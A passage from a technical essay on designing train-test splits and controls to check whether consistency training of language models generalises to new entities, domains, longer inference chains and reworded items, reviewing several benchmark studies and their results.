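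The new split also had the opposite fault. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) reports that 212 entities in WN18RR's test set never occur in training, which makes about 6.7% of the test facts impossible to predict. A link-prediction model learns about entities only from its training set, whereas a language model has usually been trained on text about an entity before consistency training begins. Holding the entity out of consistency training is therefore a fair test. But if the model has no information about the entity, a failure may reflect missing knowledge instead of incoherence.

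### Splitting by connected component

A split avoids these leaks if it keeps linked statements together:

1. Group all versions of a statement, including its rewordings, its negation and its mirror image. Treat each group as one point in a graph.
2. Draw a link between two points whenever a constraint involves both of them. Include every relation type in the evaluation, even those that a particular training run leaves out.
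3. Find the connected components. A component contains all the points that can be reached from one another by following links.
4. Assign whole components at random to training, model selection or the final test until each set is large enough.
5. Check the result with a simple program that looks up answers in the training set, reversing or rewording them where necessary. If it beats guessing on the test set, the split still leaks.

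For example, the three statements about the ages of Ann, Ben and Carl form one component, and the two statements about Ann's marriage to Ben form another, unless some constraint connects marriage with age. If the evaluator wants to test new people as well as new facts, both components must go on the same side of the split because they mention the same people. To guarantee this, the evaluator can link any two statements that share an entity, which turns the component split into an entity split.

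#### When one component holds most of the data

This procedure often produces one huge component and a few tiny ones. In a random graph, the largest component holds about 80% of the points when each point has two links on average, and about 94% when each has three. Real data usually have more links per point.

It is tempting to train on the huge component and test on the others. But the small components contain statements with few logical connections, often about obscure entities, so the model's score on them may not represent the rest of the data. There are better options:

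- **Drop links that carry no information.** Dettmers and colleagues mention that the entity "United States" has over 10,000 "was born in" links in one knowledge graph. Learning that one person was born there says almost nothing about where another was born, so these statements don't need to stay together.
- **Divide the entities and discard statements that mention both sides.** This is safe but expensive for relations between two entities. With 80% of entities in training, 64% of such statements remain for training and 4% for testing, and the other 32% are lost. Dividing the entities equally leaves 25% on each side and loses half.
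- **Cut the graph where it is thinnest.** Graph-partitioning programs find large groups with few links between them, such as separate families or regions. The evaluator then discards the constraints that cross the cut.
- **Write new test items.** A generator can produce many small, separate worlds, with invented names if necessary.

Discarding statements can change what the test measures, so the evaluator should report how many were discarded and compare the original model's scores on the kept and discarded items. FB15k-237's split removes direct links but leaves longer paths, so a model can still work out Barack Obama's nationality from his birthplace and the country that city is in. Link prediction is meant to reward that inference, but an evaluator testing coherence on new facts would need to remove those paths too.

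### Seven training entities and 85 test entities

In their first experiment, Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw with the semantic loss on facts about seven entities (albatross, adder, ant, ape, cypress, daffodil and computer) and tested it on 85 others. Macaw's F1 on facts about the new entities was 0.96, and its self-consistency on implication was 0.99.

These scores need a comparison with the original model, and with the gain on the seven training entities.

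| Measure | Seven training entities | 85 test entities |
|---|---|---|
| F1, all facts | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.81 → 0.96 |
| F1, antecedents | 0.47 → 0.98 | 0.52 → 0.79 |
| F1, consequents | 0.84 → 0.99 | 0.90 → 0.98 |
| Implication self-consistency | 0.82 → 1.00 | 0.83 → 0.99 |

Implication consistency rose by 0.16 on the new entities and 0.18 on the trained ones, so nearly 90% of the gain carried over. F1 on antecedents rose by 0.27 on the new entities, compared with 0.51 on the trained ones, so only about half of that gain carried over. The smaller carryover for antecedents makes sense because training gave the model the correct answers for the antecedents of the seven trained entities, and many of those answers don't apply to other animals.

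The split passes the component test, because every implication in BeliefBank connects two facts about the same entity. But the 0.99 doesn't necessarily show that the model became more coherent about entities in general, because the implications come from a shared list of 2,224 general rules, such as "if something is a bird, it is an animal". The training and test data each contain about 2,000 implications per entity, so they share most of these rules. A model could memorise that "bird" goes with "animal" and apply this to a sparrow without any broader tendency to respect implications.

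To separate these explanations, the evaluator can hold out rules as well as entities and score all four combinations.

| | Rules in training | Rules held out |
|---|---|---|
| **Entities in training** | In-distribution score | Does the gain extend to new rules? |
| **New entities** | Calanzone and colleagues' test | Does it extend to both at once? |

Rules, like relation types, can imply one another. For example, "birds are living things" follows from "birds are animals" and "animals are living things". The evaluator should therefore apply the component procedure to the rules too.

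The 85 entities also lack variety. Seventy-six are animals or groups of animals and nine are plants, so none resembles the computer in the training set. Some are nearly the same, such as cock, cockerel, hen, chick and chicken, or dog, puppy, hound, foxhound, poodle and German shepherd. A model that handles one of these correctly will probably handle the others. When estimating the uncertainty of a score, an evaluator should resample whole groups of related entities, because treating the 169,913 test implications as independent would make the score look far more precise than it is.

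Calanzone and colleagues conjecture that the scores were high because the facts in the two sets were semantically similar, which let consistency transfer. To support this, they measured the similarity between Macaw's internal representations of the training and test entities, but they didn't check whether the model did better on test entities that were more similar to the training ones. They also caution that this kind of similarity may not capture the features that matter. The conjecture is plausible and would be easy to test by sorting the test items by similarity and comparing scores.

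### Inherited facts in ConceptNet

Calanzone and colleagues ran a second entity test on ConceptNet, the larger collection of everyday knowledge that BeliefBank comes from. They trained LLaMa-2 7b on 1,227 constraints about six broad entities (human, mammal, dog, cat, car and boat), covering negation and implication together. They then tested it on 432 narrower entities from those six classes.

| Measure | Original model | Two examples in the prompt | After training |
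|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on facts | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Implication, against known facts | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Implication, self-consistency | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Negation | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Contraposition | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

Implication improved most, from 0.41 to 0.80, on the score that uses ConceptNet's record of which facts are true. Two example questions in the prompt were enough to produce about 70% of that gain. Self-consistency on implication rose less, from 0.63 to 0.80.

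The contraposition score fell from 0.84 to 0.59, but the original model's F1 was only 0.21, so part of its score may have come from vacuous consistency. The formula for this column is also doubtful, for the reason given with the BeliefBank transfer matrix. The negation score, which is easier to interpret, improved to 0.42 but was still below the 0.50 expected from random guessing.

The test entities had new names, but the facts about them were not independent of the training data. The researchers kept only true facts that a narrower entity shares with its class. If the model learned in training that dogs can bark, a test question might be whether poodles can. The researchers wanted to measure whether the model applies what it knows about a class to its members, and this is a reasonable test of that. But an evaluator who counted "a poodle is a dog" as a link between the two facts would put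 them in the same component and wouldn't treat the poodle fact as held out.

A stricter version would also test properties that the narrower entity doesn't share with its class, such as a poodle's curly coat, and implications between those properties. It would include false statements, so that a model that had become more likely to say "yes" would also make errors.

### Binning test items by similarity to training

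An average over new entities hides whether the gain extends evenly or only to near neighbours of the training data. The evaluator can find out by sorting the test constraints by similarity:

1. Convert every training and test statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Use an embedding model other than the one under test.
2. For each test statement, find the most similar training statement and record their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Average these values over the statements in a constraint.
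3. Sort the test constraints by this average and divide them into five bins of equal size.
4. In each bin, calculate the gain over a control model that had the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

Setting the bins by rank is better than using fixed values, because a small change in a fixed threshold can move many items to a different bin. When Calanzone and colleagues compared BeliefBank with the science statements in EntailmentBank, 41% of BeliefBank's facts had a match above 0.80, but only 2% had one above 0.90.

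The next table gives invented results for two models with the same average gain of 20 percentage points.

| Similarity to training | Gain of model A | Gain of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 22 | 45 |
| Second | 21 | 30 |
| Third | 20 | 15 |
| Fourth | 19 | 8 |
| Lowest fifth | 18 | 2 |

Model A's gain hardly depends on similarity to the training data, which is what we would expect if it had become coherent in general. Model B improved mainly on items close to its training data, so its average gain of 20 points would be a poor guide to how it handles unfamiliar subjects. With 200 constraints per bin and scores near 80%, the standard error of each gain is about 4 points if the two scores are independent. Chance could therefore easily explain model A's decline from 22 to 18, but not model B's decline.

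Sentence embeddings can overstate similarity when all the statements use the same template. "An albatross is a bird" and "a computer is a bird" may have similar embeddings because they share most of their words. A useful check is to repeat the analysis with embeddings of the entity names alone, and with a measure that needs no embeddings, such as the number of steps between two entities in a classification of animals. If the pattern appears under only one measure, it may come from that measure.

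Dissimilar items may also be harder to improve on for other reasons. They may concern rarer entities, or the original model may already do so well on them that it has little room to improve. Training another model directly on the least similar items would show how large a gain they allow.

### Transfer to other domains

A new domain is a harder test than new entities from a familiar domain because it changes the entities, the facts and often the vocabulary at once. Two studies report gains that carried over to new domains, but they differ considerably in what they held out and what they measured.

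#### Fact-checking over three knowledge graphs

In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of facts from a knowledge graph and asked whether a statement was correct. Some statements were single facts, and others joined two facts with "and" or "or". A model was consistent on "p and q" if its answer followed from its separate answers to p and q.

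They fine-tuned Llama2-13B, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 4,000 statements from Freebase, using the correct answers as the training signal. They then tested the models on Freebase, on Wikidata, and on NELL, a set of facts that a program collected from the web. The Wikidata test covered only single facts. The table gives consistency before and after fine-tuning, averaged over the three models.

| Statement | Freebase (trained) | NELL | Wikidata |
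|---|---|---|---|
| Fact and its "negation" | 0.74 → 0.92 | 0.61 → 0.90 | 0.75 → 0.85 |
| p and q | 0.61 → 0.84 | 0.73 → 0.87 | – |
| p or q | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.89 → 0.86 | – |

Averaged over the three kinds of statement, the gain in consistency on NELL was 90% of the gain on Freebase. This is strong transfer, but it was uneven. Consistency on "or" statements fell for the two smaller models on both Freebase and NELL. On Wikidata, almost all of the improvement came from Gemma-2B, which rose from 0.52 to 0.80, while each Llama model gained 0.01.

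The facts came from a new source, but the prompt format, answer words and operators stayed the same. The correct answer always depended on whether the statement's facts appeared in the list. A model could therefore succeed on NELL by learning to search a list more carefully. This skill would help with any knowledge graph, but it wouldn't necessarily help the model reconcile its own beliefs when there is no list.

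The "negation" score also measures only whether a model accepts one of two statements and rejects the other. Ghosh and colleagues made each negation by replacing the object of a true fact with a wrong one, so "the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi" became a statement naming a town in Iran. In their results, the consistency score is almost exactly 2 × accuracy − 1. After fine-tuning on Freebase, for example, Llama2-7B had an accuracy of 0.97 and a consistency of 0.94. This happens when a model almost never gets both statements in a pair wrong, and it means the consistency score adds almost no information to the accuracy.

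On more complex NELL statements, of the form "p and (q or r)", Llama2-13B's consistency rose from 0.75 to 0.85, but its accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.38.

The researchers also weakened the split when they chose their models. They saved a version after each of 20 passes through the training data, then picked the best one separately for each dataset and kind of statement, using an evaluation set from the same dataset. The NELL results therefore come from models chosen for their performance on NELL, and the scores in the table may come from different models. To test transfer, researchers should choose one version using only data from the training domain.

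#### From symbolic puzzles to realistic tasks

In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) used test tasks that differed much more from the training tasks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 abstract puzzles that required no world knowledge. In the deduction puzzles, the model had to find truth values that satisfied a logical formula. In the induction puzzles, it continued a sequence of numbers. In the abduction puzzles, it worked backwards from a goal to the conditions that would make it true. A larger "teacher" model supplied worked solutions for training.

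The researchers then tested both models on five tasks in ordinary language and reported gains of up to 14.6 percentage points. That figure is the best of 320 results, because they tried 64 combinations of model, teacher, puzzle type and training method on each task. The table shows how many of the 64 improved on the original model.

| Task | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|
| αNLI: choose the likeliest explanation | 50 of 64 |
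| RECV: judge claims against evidence | 44 of 64 |
| FOLIO: draw logical conclusions from stated premises | 41 of 64 |
| WinoWhy: recognise valid reasons | 18 of 64 |
| True Detective: solve detective puzzles | 13 of 64 |

The 14.6-point gain, from 48.6% to 63.2%, was on WinoWhy, where most combinations made the model worse. Another combination cut Qwen's score on the same task from 71.0% to 19.8%. Averaged over the five tasks, 30 of the 64 combinations beat the original model. The best combination gained 3.8 points and the worst lost 13.1.

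In 30 of 32 combinations, Llama improved on FOLIO, where the premises are given and the model must decide what follows from them. On the detective puzzles, it got worse in 31 of 32. So training on abstract logic seems to help with tasks that state a logical problem in words, and to help much less, or do harm, when the model has to find the relevant clues in a long story.

This is the cleanest split discussed here, because the training puzzles share no facts or subjects with the test tasks. But the study compares the trained models only with the original models and their teachers. It has no control that learned from the same teacher on material unrelated to logic, so some of the gains may come from imitating the teacher's style or answer format. Cao and colleagues also measured accuracy, not consistency. Their results are evidence about whether reasoning skills transfer across domains, but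 only indirect evidence about whether a tendency to avoid contradictions does.

#### Designing a domain split

The table lists what was new in each of these tests and what the test shared with the training data.

| Test | New | Shared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Calanzone and colleagues, BeliefBank | 85 entities | Rules, properties, sentence templates, broad subject area |
| Calanzone and colleagues, ConceptNet | 432 narrower entities | Facts about the parent classes, relation types |
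| Ghosh and colleagues | Sources of facts | Task, operators, prompt format, answer words |
| Cao and colleagues | Subjects, facts, wording and task | General kinds of reasoning |

None of them tests whether training a model to be consistent about animals makes it more consistent about law or medicine. An evaluator can test this by writing constraints for several domains with the same relation types, templates and answer words, so that only the subject matter changes. The evaluator can then train on all but one domain, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each domain, since any single domain may happen to be easy or hard.

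The evaluator should also search for facts and rules that the domains share. For example, medicine and zoology both contain "mammals have lungs", and almost every domain has rules about time and place. As with held-out relation types, the evaluator should train a model directly on each held-out domain to show how large a gain is possible.

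## Holding out longer chains of inference

A model that handles chains of two links may still fail on chains of eight. An evaluator can check this by training the model on chains of two or three links and testing it on longer ones. *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning* (2018) proposed this split for short stories about families, and *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) developed it into a full benchmark.

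Each CLUTRR story mentions several family relationships, and the model has to work out one that the story leaves out. If Alice is Bob's mother and Jim is Alice's father, then Jim is Bob's grandfather, an inference that takes a chain of two links. Sinha and colleagues trained several models on chains of two and three links and tested them on chains of up to ten. Every model's accuracy fell steadily as the chains got longer. Adding four-link chains to the training data helped all of them.

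Much of the text models' difficulty came from reading unfamiliar sentences rather than from logic. The test stories used paraphrases that were absent from training, and the models that read them did much worse than a graph network that received the relationships directly. When the test reused the training paraphrases, the text models were competitive with the graph network.

Human crowdworkers with limited time also did worse on longer chains, getting more than 70% right on chains of up to three links but only 40–50% on longer ones. Trained annotators with unlimited time got everything right. A decline with length therefore does not by itself show that a model or a person is incoherent.

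### Changing only the length

Longer chains usually come with longer texts and more irrelevant material. In *CRiT-QA* (2026), four-step questions include more misleading paragraphs than two-step questions, by design. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score fell from 52.8 on two steps to 36.1 on four, but the extra paragraphs could explain some or all of the drop.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) comes closer to separating the two effects, because it scores each length with clean evidence and with buried evidence. Between two and five steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 100% to 57.1% with clean evidence and from 91.7% to 38.1% with buried evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 100% to 66.7% in both conditions. Length therefore affected both models' scores, though each five-step score comes from only 21 runs and has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

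If the prompt supplies the facts, an evaluator can match the texts in four ways:

- Use the same number of distracting facts at every length, and pad the shorter problems with sentences that state no relationship until all the texts are equally long.
- Use the same kind of distracting facts. CLUTRR's graph network scored 100% on clean stories. It scored 80% when the stories included facts about unconnected people, but 24% when the extra facts formed a second route between two people on the chain.
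- Draw names and relationship words from the same lists at every length, and put the facts in random order.
- Include every individual rule in the training data. Sinha and colleagues held out some combinations of rules, but only for chains longer than two links, so that the models could still learn how each pair of relationships combines.

Tests of stored beliefs need less matching, since "Is a poodle a dog?" is about as long as "Is a poodle a living thing?" But chain length is easier to miscount in these tests. If the full chain runs from poodle to dog, mammal, animal and living thing, a training constraint that goes from poodle to mammal and from mammal to living thing has only two links but teaches the conclusion of a four-link chain. The evaluator should therefore measure distance along the full chain and keep training and test chains in separate connected components.

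The amount of reasoning a model may write also has to stay the same. According to *Think Fast* (2026), the best models can reliably follow only five or six steps without writing anything down. Calanzone and colleagues allowed LLaMa-2 four tokens (short pieces of text) per answer. Under such a limit, worse performance on long chains may reflect how much the model can compute without writing, so the test is worth running both with and without written reasoning.

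### The decline to expect from small errors

If a model gets each step right with probability s, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole chain of k steps right with probability s^k. With s = 0.95, it gets 90% of two-step chains right, 81% of four-step chains and 66% of eight-step chains. This decline involves no failure of coherence, because the model is equally reliable at every step.

Guessing makes this decline look smaller. If the model guesses on yes-or-no questions whenever it has made an error, its expected scores are 95%, 91% and 83%.

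*Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) applies the same calculation to questions that take three to five steps. It estimates an error rate of 2.8% per step for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.5% for a model trained on the subject. These rates describe only the decline in accuracy after three steps. At 2.8% per step, Gemini's accuracy after three steps would be 91.8%, but it scored 86.9%, so some of its errors probably don't depend on the number of steps.

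An evaluator should estimate both the starting accuracy and how fast it declines as chains get longer, for example by fitting a × s^k to the scores, where a is the starting accuracy, s is the fraction of accuracy kept with each added step, and k is the number of steps. If consistency training raises only a, accuracy improves by the same proportion at every length, whereas if it raises s, the proportional improvement grows with length.

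### Separating weak links from failure to chain

To find out why a model fails on long chains, the evaluator asks about each link separately and then about the conclusion. This gives two curves. One is the share of chains in which the model accepts every link. The other is conditional self-consistency, the share of those chains in which it also accepts the conclusion. (BECEL's conditional inconsistency works similarly, but requires correct answers to the source items.)

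The first curve should fall with length, since a longer chain has more links to reject. The second shouldn't fall in the same way, because it leaves out every chain with a rejected link. The table gives invented results for two models that both get 66% of eight-link chains completely right.

| Links | Model A accepts every link | Model A then accepts the conclusion | Model B accepts every link | Model B then accepts the conclusion |
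|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 4 | 81% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| 8 | 66% | 100% | 100% | 66% |

Model A lacks some of the facts, but its conclusions always follow from its own answers. Model B has all the facts but often fails to combine them. Consistency training should help model B, while model A mostly needs better information.

A small decline in conditional self-consistency as chains get longer doesn't rule out coherence, since mistakes in combining links can also cause it. The test after training is whether this decline has become slower, relative to a control model, at chain lengths absent from the training data.

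The second curve also has a weakness, because chains in which a model accepts all eight links probably concern familiar subjects and may be easier than the average two-link chain. To correct for this, the evaluator can also test shorter stretches of the eight-link chains that the model fully accepts. This requires a large initial set of chains. If the model accepts each link independently with a probability of 0.8, only about 168 of 1,000 eight-link chains remain.

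An evaluator can find where a chain breaks by asking about the intermediate conclusions. Suppose a model agrees that Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl, Carl is older than Dora, and Dora is older than Eve, but denies that Ann is older than Eve. The evaluator asks whether Ann is older than Carl and whether she is older than Dora. If the model accepts the first and rejects the second, it has broken a two-link constraint, because Ann must be older than Dora if she is older than Carl and Carl is older than Dora.

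Every failed chain contains at least one break like this. A model that breaks each of these two-link constraints in 1% of cases will therefore fail on at most 7% of eight-link chains. The constraints involve people who are far apart in the chain, so good results on neighbours don't guarantee good results on long chains.

### Shortcuts through long chains

A model can score well on some tests by agreeing with everything. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open models chains of up to 128 "if" rules, for which the right answer was always "true". Fourteen of the models scored at least 95% at the full length. In another part of the test, the researchers added a premise that contradicted the middle of a five-step chain, and counted only "indeterminate" as correct. The seven models tuned to answer directly all scored 100% on the longest chains but only 0%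 to 0.3% on this part, which is almost the same as a model would score by always answering "true".

The contradiction items are also imperfect evidence. As Islam and colleagues acknowledge, the prompt didn't explain how to treat conflicting premises, and in classical logic such premises imply every statement. A cleaner test uses two versions of each chain, one complete and one with a random link replaced by an irrelevant fact, so that the conclusion no longer follows. The model passes only if it accepts the conclusion in the complete version and says that it can't tell in the broken one.

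A model may also answer from the first and last entities alone. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, arranged symbols in several separate lines and trained small networks to judge whether one symbol leads to another. The two symbols came from the same line when the answer was yes and from different lines when it was no. A network could succeed by learning which line each symbol belongs to, without learning the order of symbols within a line. Tong and colleagues left reversed pairs from the same line for later work. An evaluation of transitivity needs these pairs because they require the model to use the order.

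A model can also guess answers about people at the ends of a chain. If the text mentions Ann only as older than someone else, the model can guess that she is older than anyone in the question. Questions should therefore compare people in the middle of a longer chain. Names can also reveal the order. Islam and colleagues switched to random labels because the letters A, B and C in their early versions matched the direction of the chain.

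The proportion of true to false answers has to be the same at every chain length. In one of Tong and colleagues' datasets, the share of true statements differed so much between short and long proofs that guessing "true" and "false" in the same proportions as in the training data would have scored well below 50% on the long ones. A model can lose accuracy in such a test because of how often it answers "true".

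### EntailmentBank and the BeliefBank-trained models

Calanzone and colleagues trained their LLaMa-2 7b models only on BeliefBank, then tested them on EntailmentBank's science arguments. The test has 302 trees of statements, up to five levels deep, with 805 constraints. In one tree, the facts that ice melts and that melting is a phase change imply that the ice changes phase. Phase changes don't alter mass, so the ice keeps its mass.

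The table gives self-consistency by depth, averaged over two pairs of answer words.

| Trained on | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Negation | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Implication | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Training on negation alone did not help. The researchers had expected this because EntailmentBank contains only implications. They take the steady 0.98 as evidence that implication training generalises to new constraints of the same type.

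A habit of agreeing could account for nearly all of the implication-trained model's consistency. All 2,635 statements in the test count as true, and the model answered "yes" to 2,557 of them in the "yes/no" format and "true" to 2,441 in the "true/false" format. Since each constraint has about two premises, a model that accepted statements at random at those rates would satisfy about 97% of constraints with "yes/no" and 94% with "true/false". The trained model scored 99% and about 97%.

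The original model's decline is also doubtful evidence about depth. Its consistency fell from 1.00 at depth 1 to 0.46 at depth 5 with "yes/no" answers, but rose from 0.73 to 0.80 with "true/false" answers. In the "yes/no" format, the model answered "no" only six times and gave 1,441 invalid answers, so nearly all of its violations must have come from invalid answers.

Even with valid answers, this test wouldn't show whether a model can follow a long chain, because it checks each implication in a tree separately. A stronger version would test the model on the final conclusion in trees where the model accepts all the starting facts and every implication, and would also include false conclusions.

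### Training on shorter proofs

In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) introduced FineLogic, an evaluation framework, and used it to study how the style of training solutions affects reasoning. They fine-tuned two models on logic problems of up to 15 steps and tested them on problems of up to 19. The training solutions were written either in ordinary language or in logical symbols. "Structured" symbolic solutions included translations of all the facts, while "filtered" ones included only the facts the proof needed.

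| Model and training | 0–3 steps | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12–15 | 16–19 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 40.5% | 30.0% | 24.0% | 27.0% | 25.5% |
| Llama, ordinary language | 89.5% | 72.5% | 52.0% | 56.5% | 46.0% |
| Llama, structured symbols | 88.5% | 78.5% | 65.0% | 66.0% | 58.5% |
| Llama, filtered symbols | 72.0% | 73.0% | 67.5% | 72.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 69.0% | 45.5% | 45.0% | 38.5% | 36.0% |
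| Qwen, ordinary language | 93.5% | 78.5% | 67.5% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen, structured symbols | 74.5% | 65.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen, filtered symbols | 68.0% | 59.5% | 48.0% | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Training in ordinary language generalised well to the held-out lengths only for Qwen, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that it generalises well even to long chains. Llama did considerably better after training on either of these two symbolic styles than after training in ordinary language. Each range contains 200 problems, so a difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5 points. Llama's 16.5-point gap is therefore convincing, while Qwen's 7.5-point gap is much less so.

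These problems were half provable and half disprovable, so guessing between the two would score 50%. Llama trained in ordinary language fell below that on the longest problems. (The original models may score lower still because they could also answer "unknown".)

The models kept much of their gain beyond the trained lengths. With filtered symbols, Llama's gain over the original model was 45 points at 12–15 steps and 37 points at 16–19 steps. With ordinary language, the gains were 29.5 and 20.5 points. But 16 steps is only slightly more than 15. A test of general coherence should go well beyond the trained range, for example by training on three steps and testing on 12.

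A model can also reach right answers on long problems through bad reasoning. Llama trained in ordinary language answered 67.5% of all the problems correctly, but every step was valid in only 40.9% of its solutions. GPT-4.1-mini graded the steps with just over 98% accuracy. Grading errors add up over many steps, like reasoning errors, so at 98% accuracy it would misjudge at least one step in about 18% of ten-step solutions.

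Models are also more likely to run out of space on longer problems. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned language models on proofs of up to median length and tested them on longer ones. Writing out a proof before answering improved results on varied collections of statements but worsened them on a narrow set with very long proofs, where a 7-billion-parameter model did up to 50 percentage points better when it answered directly. An important reason was that the proof-writing models often failed to finish.

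Islam and colleagues leave unfinished answers out of their accuracy scores and count them separately. This avoids confusing a limit on output with a logical error, but it can leave very little data. One model's score at 128 steps is based on three of 20 problems. An evaluator should report the share of unfinished answers at each length, and also the accuracy with those answers counted as wrong.

### Results for reasoning models

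*LogiConBench*, a benchmark submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, generates graphs of logically related statements, so its designers can control how many steps separate the statements. In one task, a model sees two to five statements, each labelled true or false, and decides whether the labels contradict one another. The main results cover 14 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and group the scores by the number of statements instead of by the number of steps between them.

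| Model | Labels that fit together, 2 → 5 statements | Labels that conflict, 2 → 5 statements |
|---|---|---|
| grok-4-fast | 95.3% → 74.9% | 93.4% → 96.9% |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% → 78.4% | 91.7% → 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.5% → 63.7% | 94.7% → 95.3% |

These models got worse only at recognising sets without a contradiction. Each additional statement may give a model another chance to wrongly report a contradiction. An evaluator who reported only the average would miss this decline, so consistent and inconsistent items need separate scores at each length.

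In a harder task, the model must list every combination of labels that is free of contradiction. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 gave a complete and correct list 34% of the time on average, and 58% of the time when the statements were only a few steps apart. The smaller number of steps probably explains some of that difference, though closely connected statements may be easier in other ways too.

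*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) reports how newer models' accuracy on a yes-or-no task changes with the number of inference steps. Most models' accuracy declined sharply after 10 steps. GPT-5.5 remained highly accurate until 16. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 until 12 steps, but its accuracy was close to chance by 22.

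Much smaller models were nearly perfect on Islam and colleagues' 128-step chains, so the number of steps in one test is a poor guide to difficulty in another. An evaluator should run the original model on chains of many different lengths before choosing which lengths to use for training and testing. If the model is almost perfect at some length, it has little room to improve there, and if it is guessing, a real improvement on individual steps may be too small to raise the score on the whole chain.

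## Controls that expose memorised templates

Even if a test uses new relations, new entities and longer chains, its sentences may still come from the templates that produced the training data. A model that has learned how to respond to those templates will do well on the test without being coherent. No single control catches every shortcut, but evaluators can check for memorised templates by rewording the items, varying the operator word, renaming the entities, hiding part of the input, or adding foils, which look like trained items but have a different answer.

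### Rewording the items

The evaluator writes two kinds of rewrite for each test item. A surface rewrite changes the grammar but not the logic, for example by putting a sentence in the passive voice. A logical rewrite changes the logical form but preserves the answer or predictably reverses it, as contraposition and double negation do. If a gain from training disappears under both, the model has probably learned only particular sentences. If the gain survives only the surface rewrite, the model handles new grammar but hasn't learned the logic.

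*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* pairs each of its 350 base questions with four rewrites. The table shows the share of questions that models answered correctly in both the base form and the rewrite. The last column shows the share they answered correctly in all five versions.

| Model | Base question | Passive voice | Contraposition | Double negation | All five versions |
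|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 98.7% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 94.3% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 96.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini scored 26.3 points lower on its weakest logical rewrite than on the passive-voice rewrite. Without the passive-voice rewrite, an evaluator couldn't have ruled out that any change of wording confuses the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, scored slightly lower on passive voice than on contraposition.

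The last column is a joint score, so errors on different rewrites add up. If GPT-5.4-mini's errors on the four most common rewrites were independent, it would get all four right for about 57% of questions. Its errors on contraposition and double negation are therefore enough to explain the 60.3%.

Rewrites can also be mislabelled. One base question is whether it is true that cats are mammals. Its "passive voice" version is whether that statement is accurate according to established facts, which isn't passive. Its "contrapositive" is whether a claim that cats are not mammals would be incorrect. Both are reasonable rewordings, but they make it less clear what each column measures.

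The scoring rule also counts a cautious answer as an inconsistency. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some", up from 5 without reasoning. The benchmark marks all 119 as wrong, and the model's score for all five versions in this category fell from 92% to 20%. The overall score stayed at exactly 86.6%, partly because the score on nested negation rose from 50% to 94%. Evaluators should report wrong answers, contradictions and refusals to decide separately. They should also check the labels of such questions, because "all dragons breathe fire" implies "some dragons breathe fire" only if dragons exist.

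### Using several forms of the operator

To catch a model that only reacts to the word "not", the evaluator expresses negation in several ways, including some absent from training, and scores each one separately.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind from six existing benchmarks. They negated each question with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any answer except Madrid is acceptable. When a question needed a helper verb before "not" would fit, they added the verb to the original question too, so that each pair differed only in the negation. They kept all versions of a question on the same side of the train-test split.

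The forms of negation are not fully interchangeable. A judge model rejected 17% of the 126,756 pairs, mostly because the negation changed the meaning of the question. "Never" accounted for 84% of those cases. Kolkata was once the capital of British India, so it might be a good answer to "What is not the capital of India?" but a bad one to "What is never the capital of India?"

The researchers tested eight models on the remaining pairs and counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation. The models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of these cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

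#### How the models process negation

Yoon and colleagues then examined the models' internal activity, mainly in Gemma 3 12B. Negation shifted the activity at the end of the prompt in a similar direction whatever the question was. Removing that shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The shift had three effects:

- Attention heads that normally retrieve the original answer became less active in doing so. (Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information from one word to another.)
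- Other attention heads strengthened the category of the answer, such as "city".
- Some neurons promoted a favourite member of that category, such as Paris.
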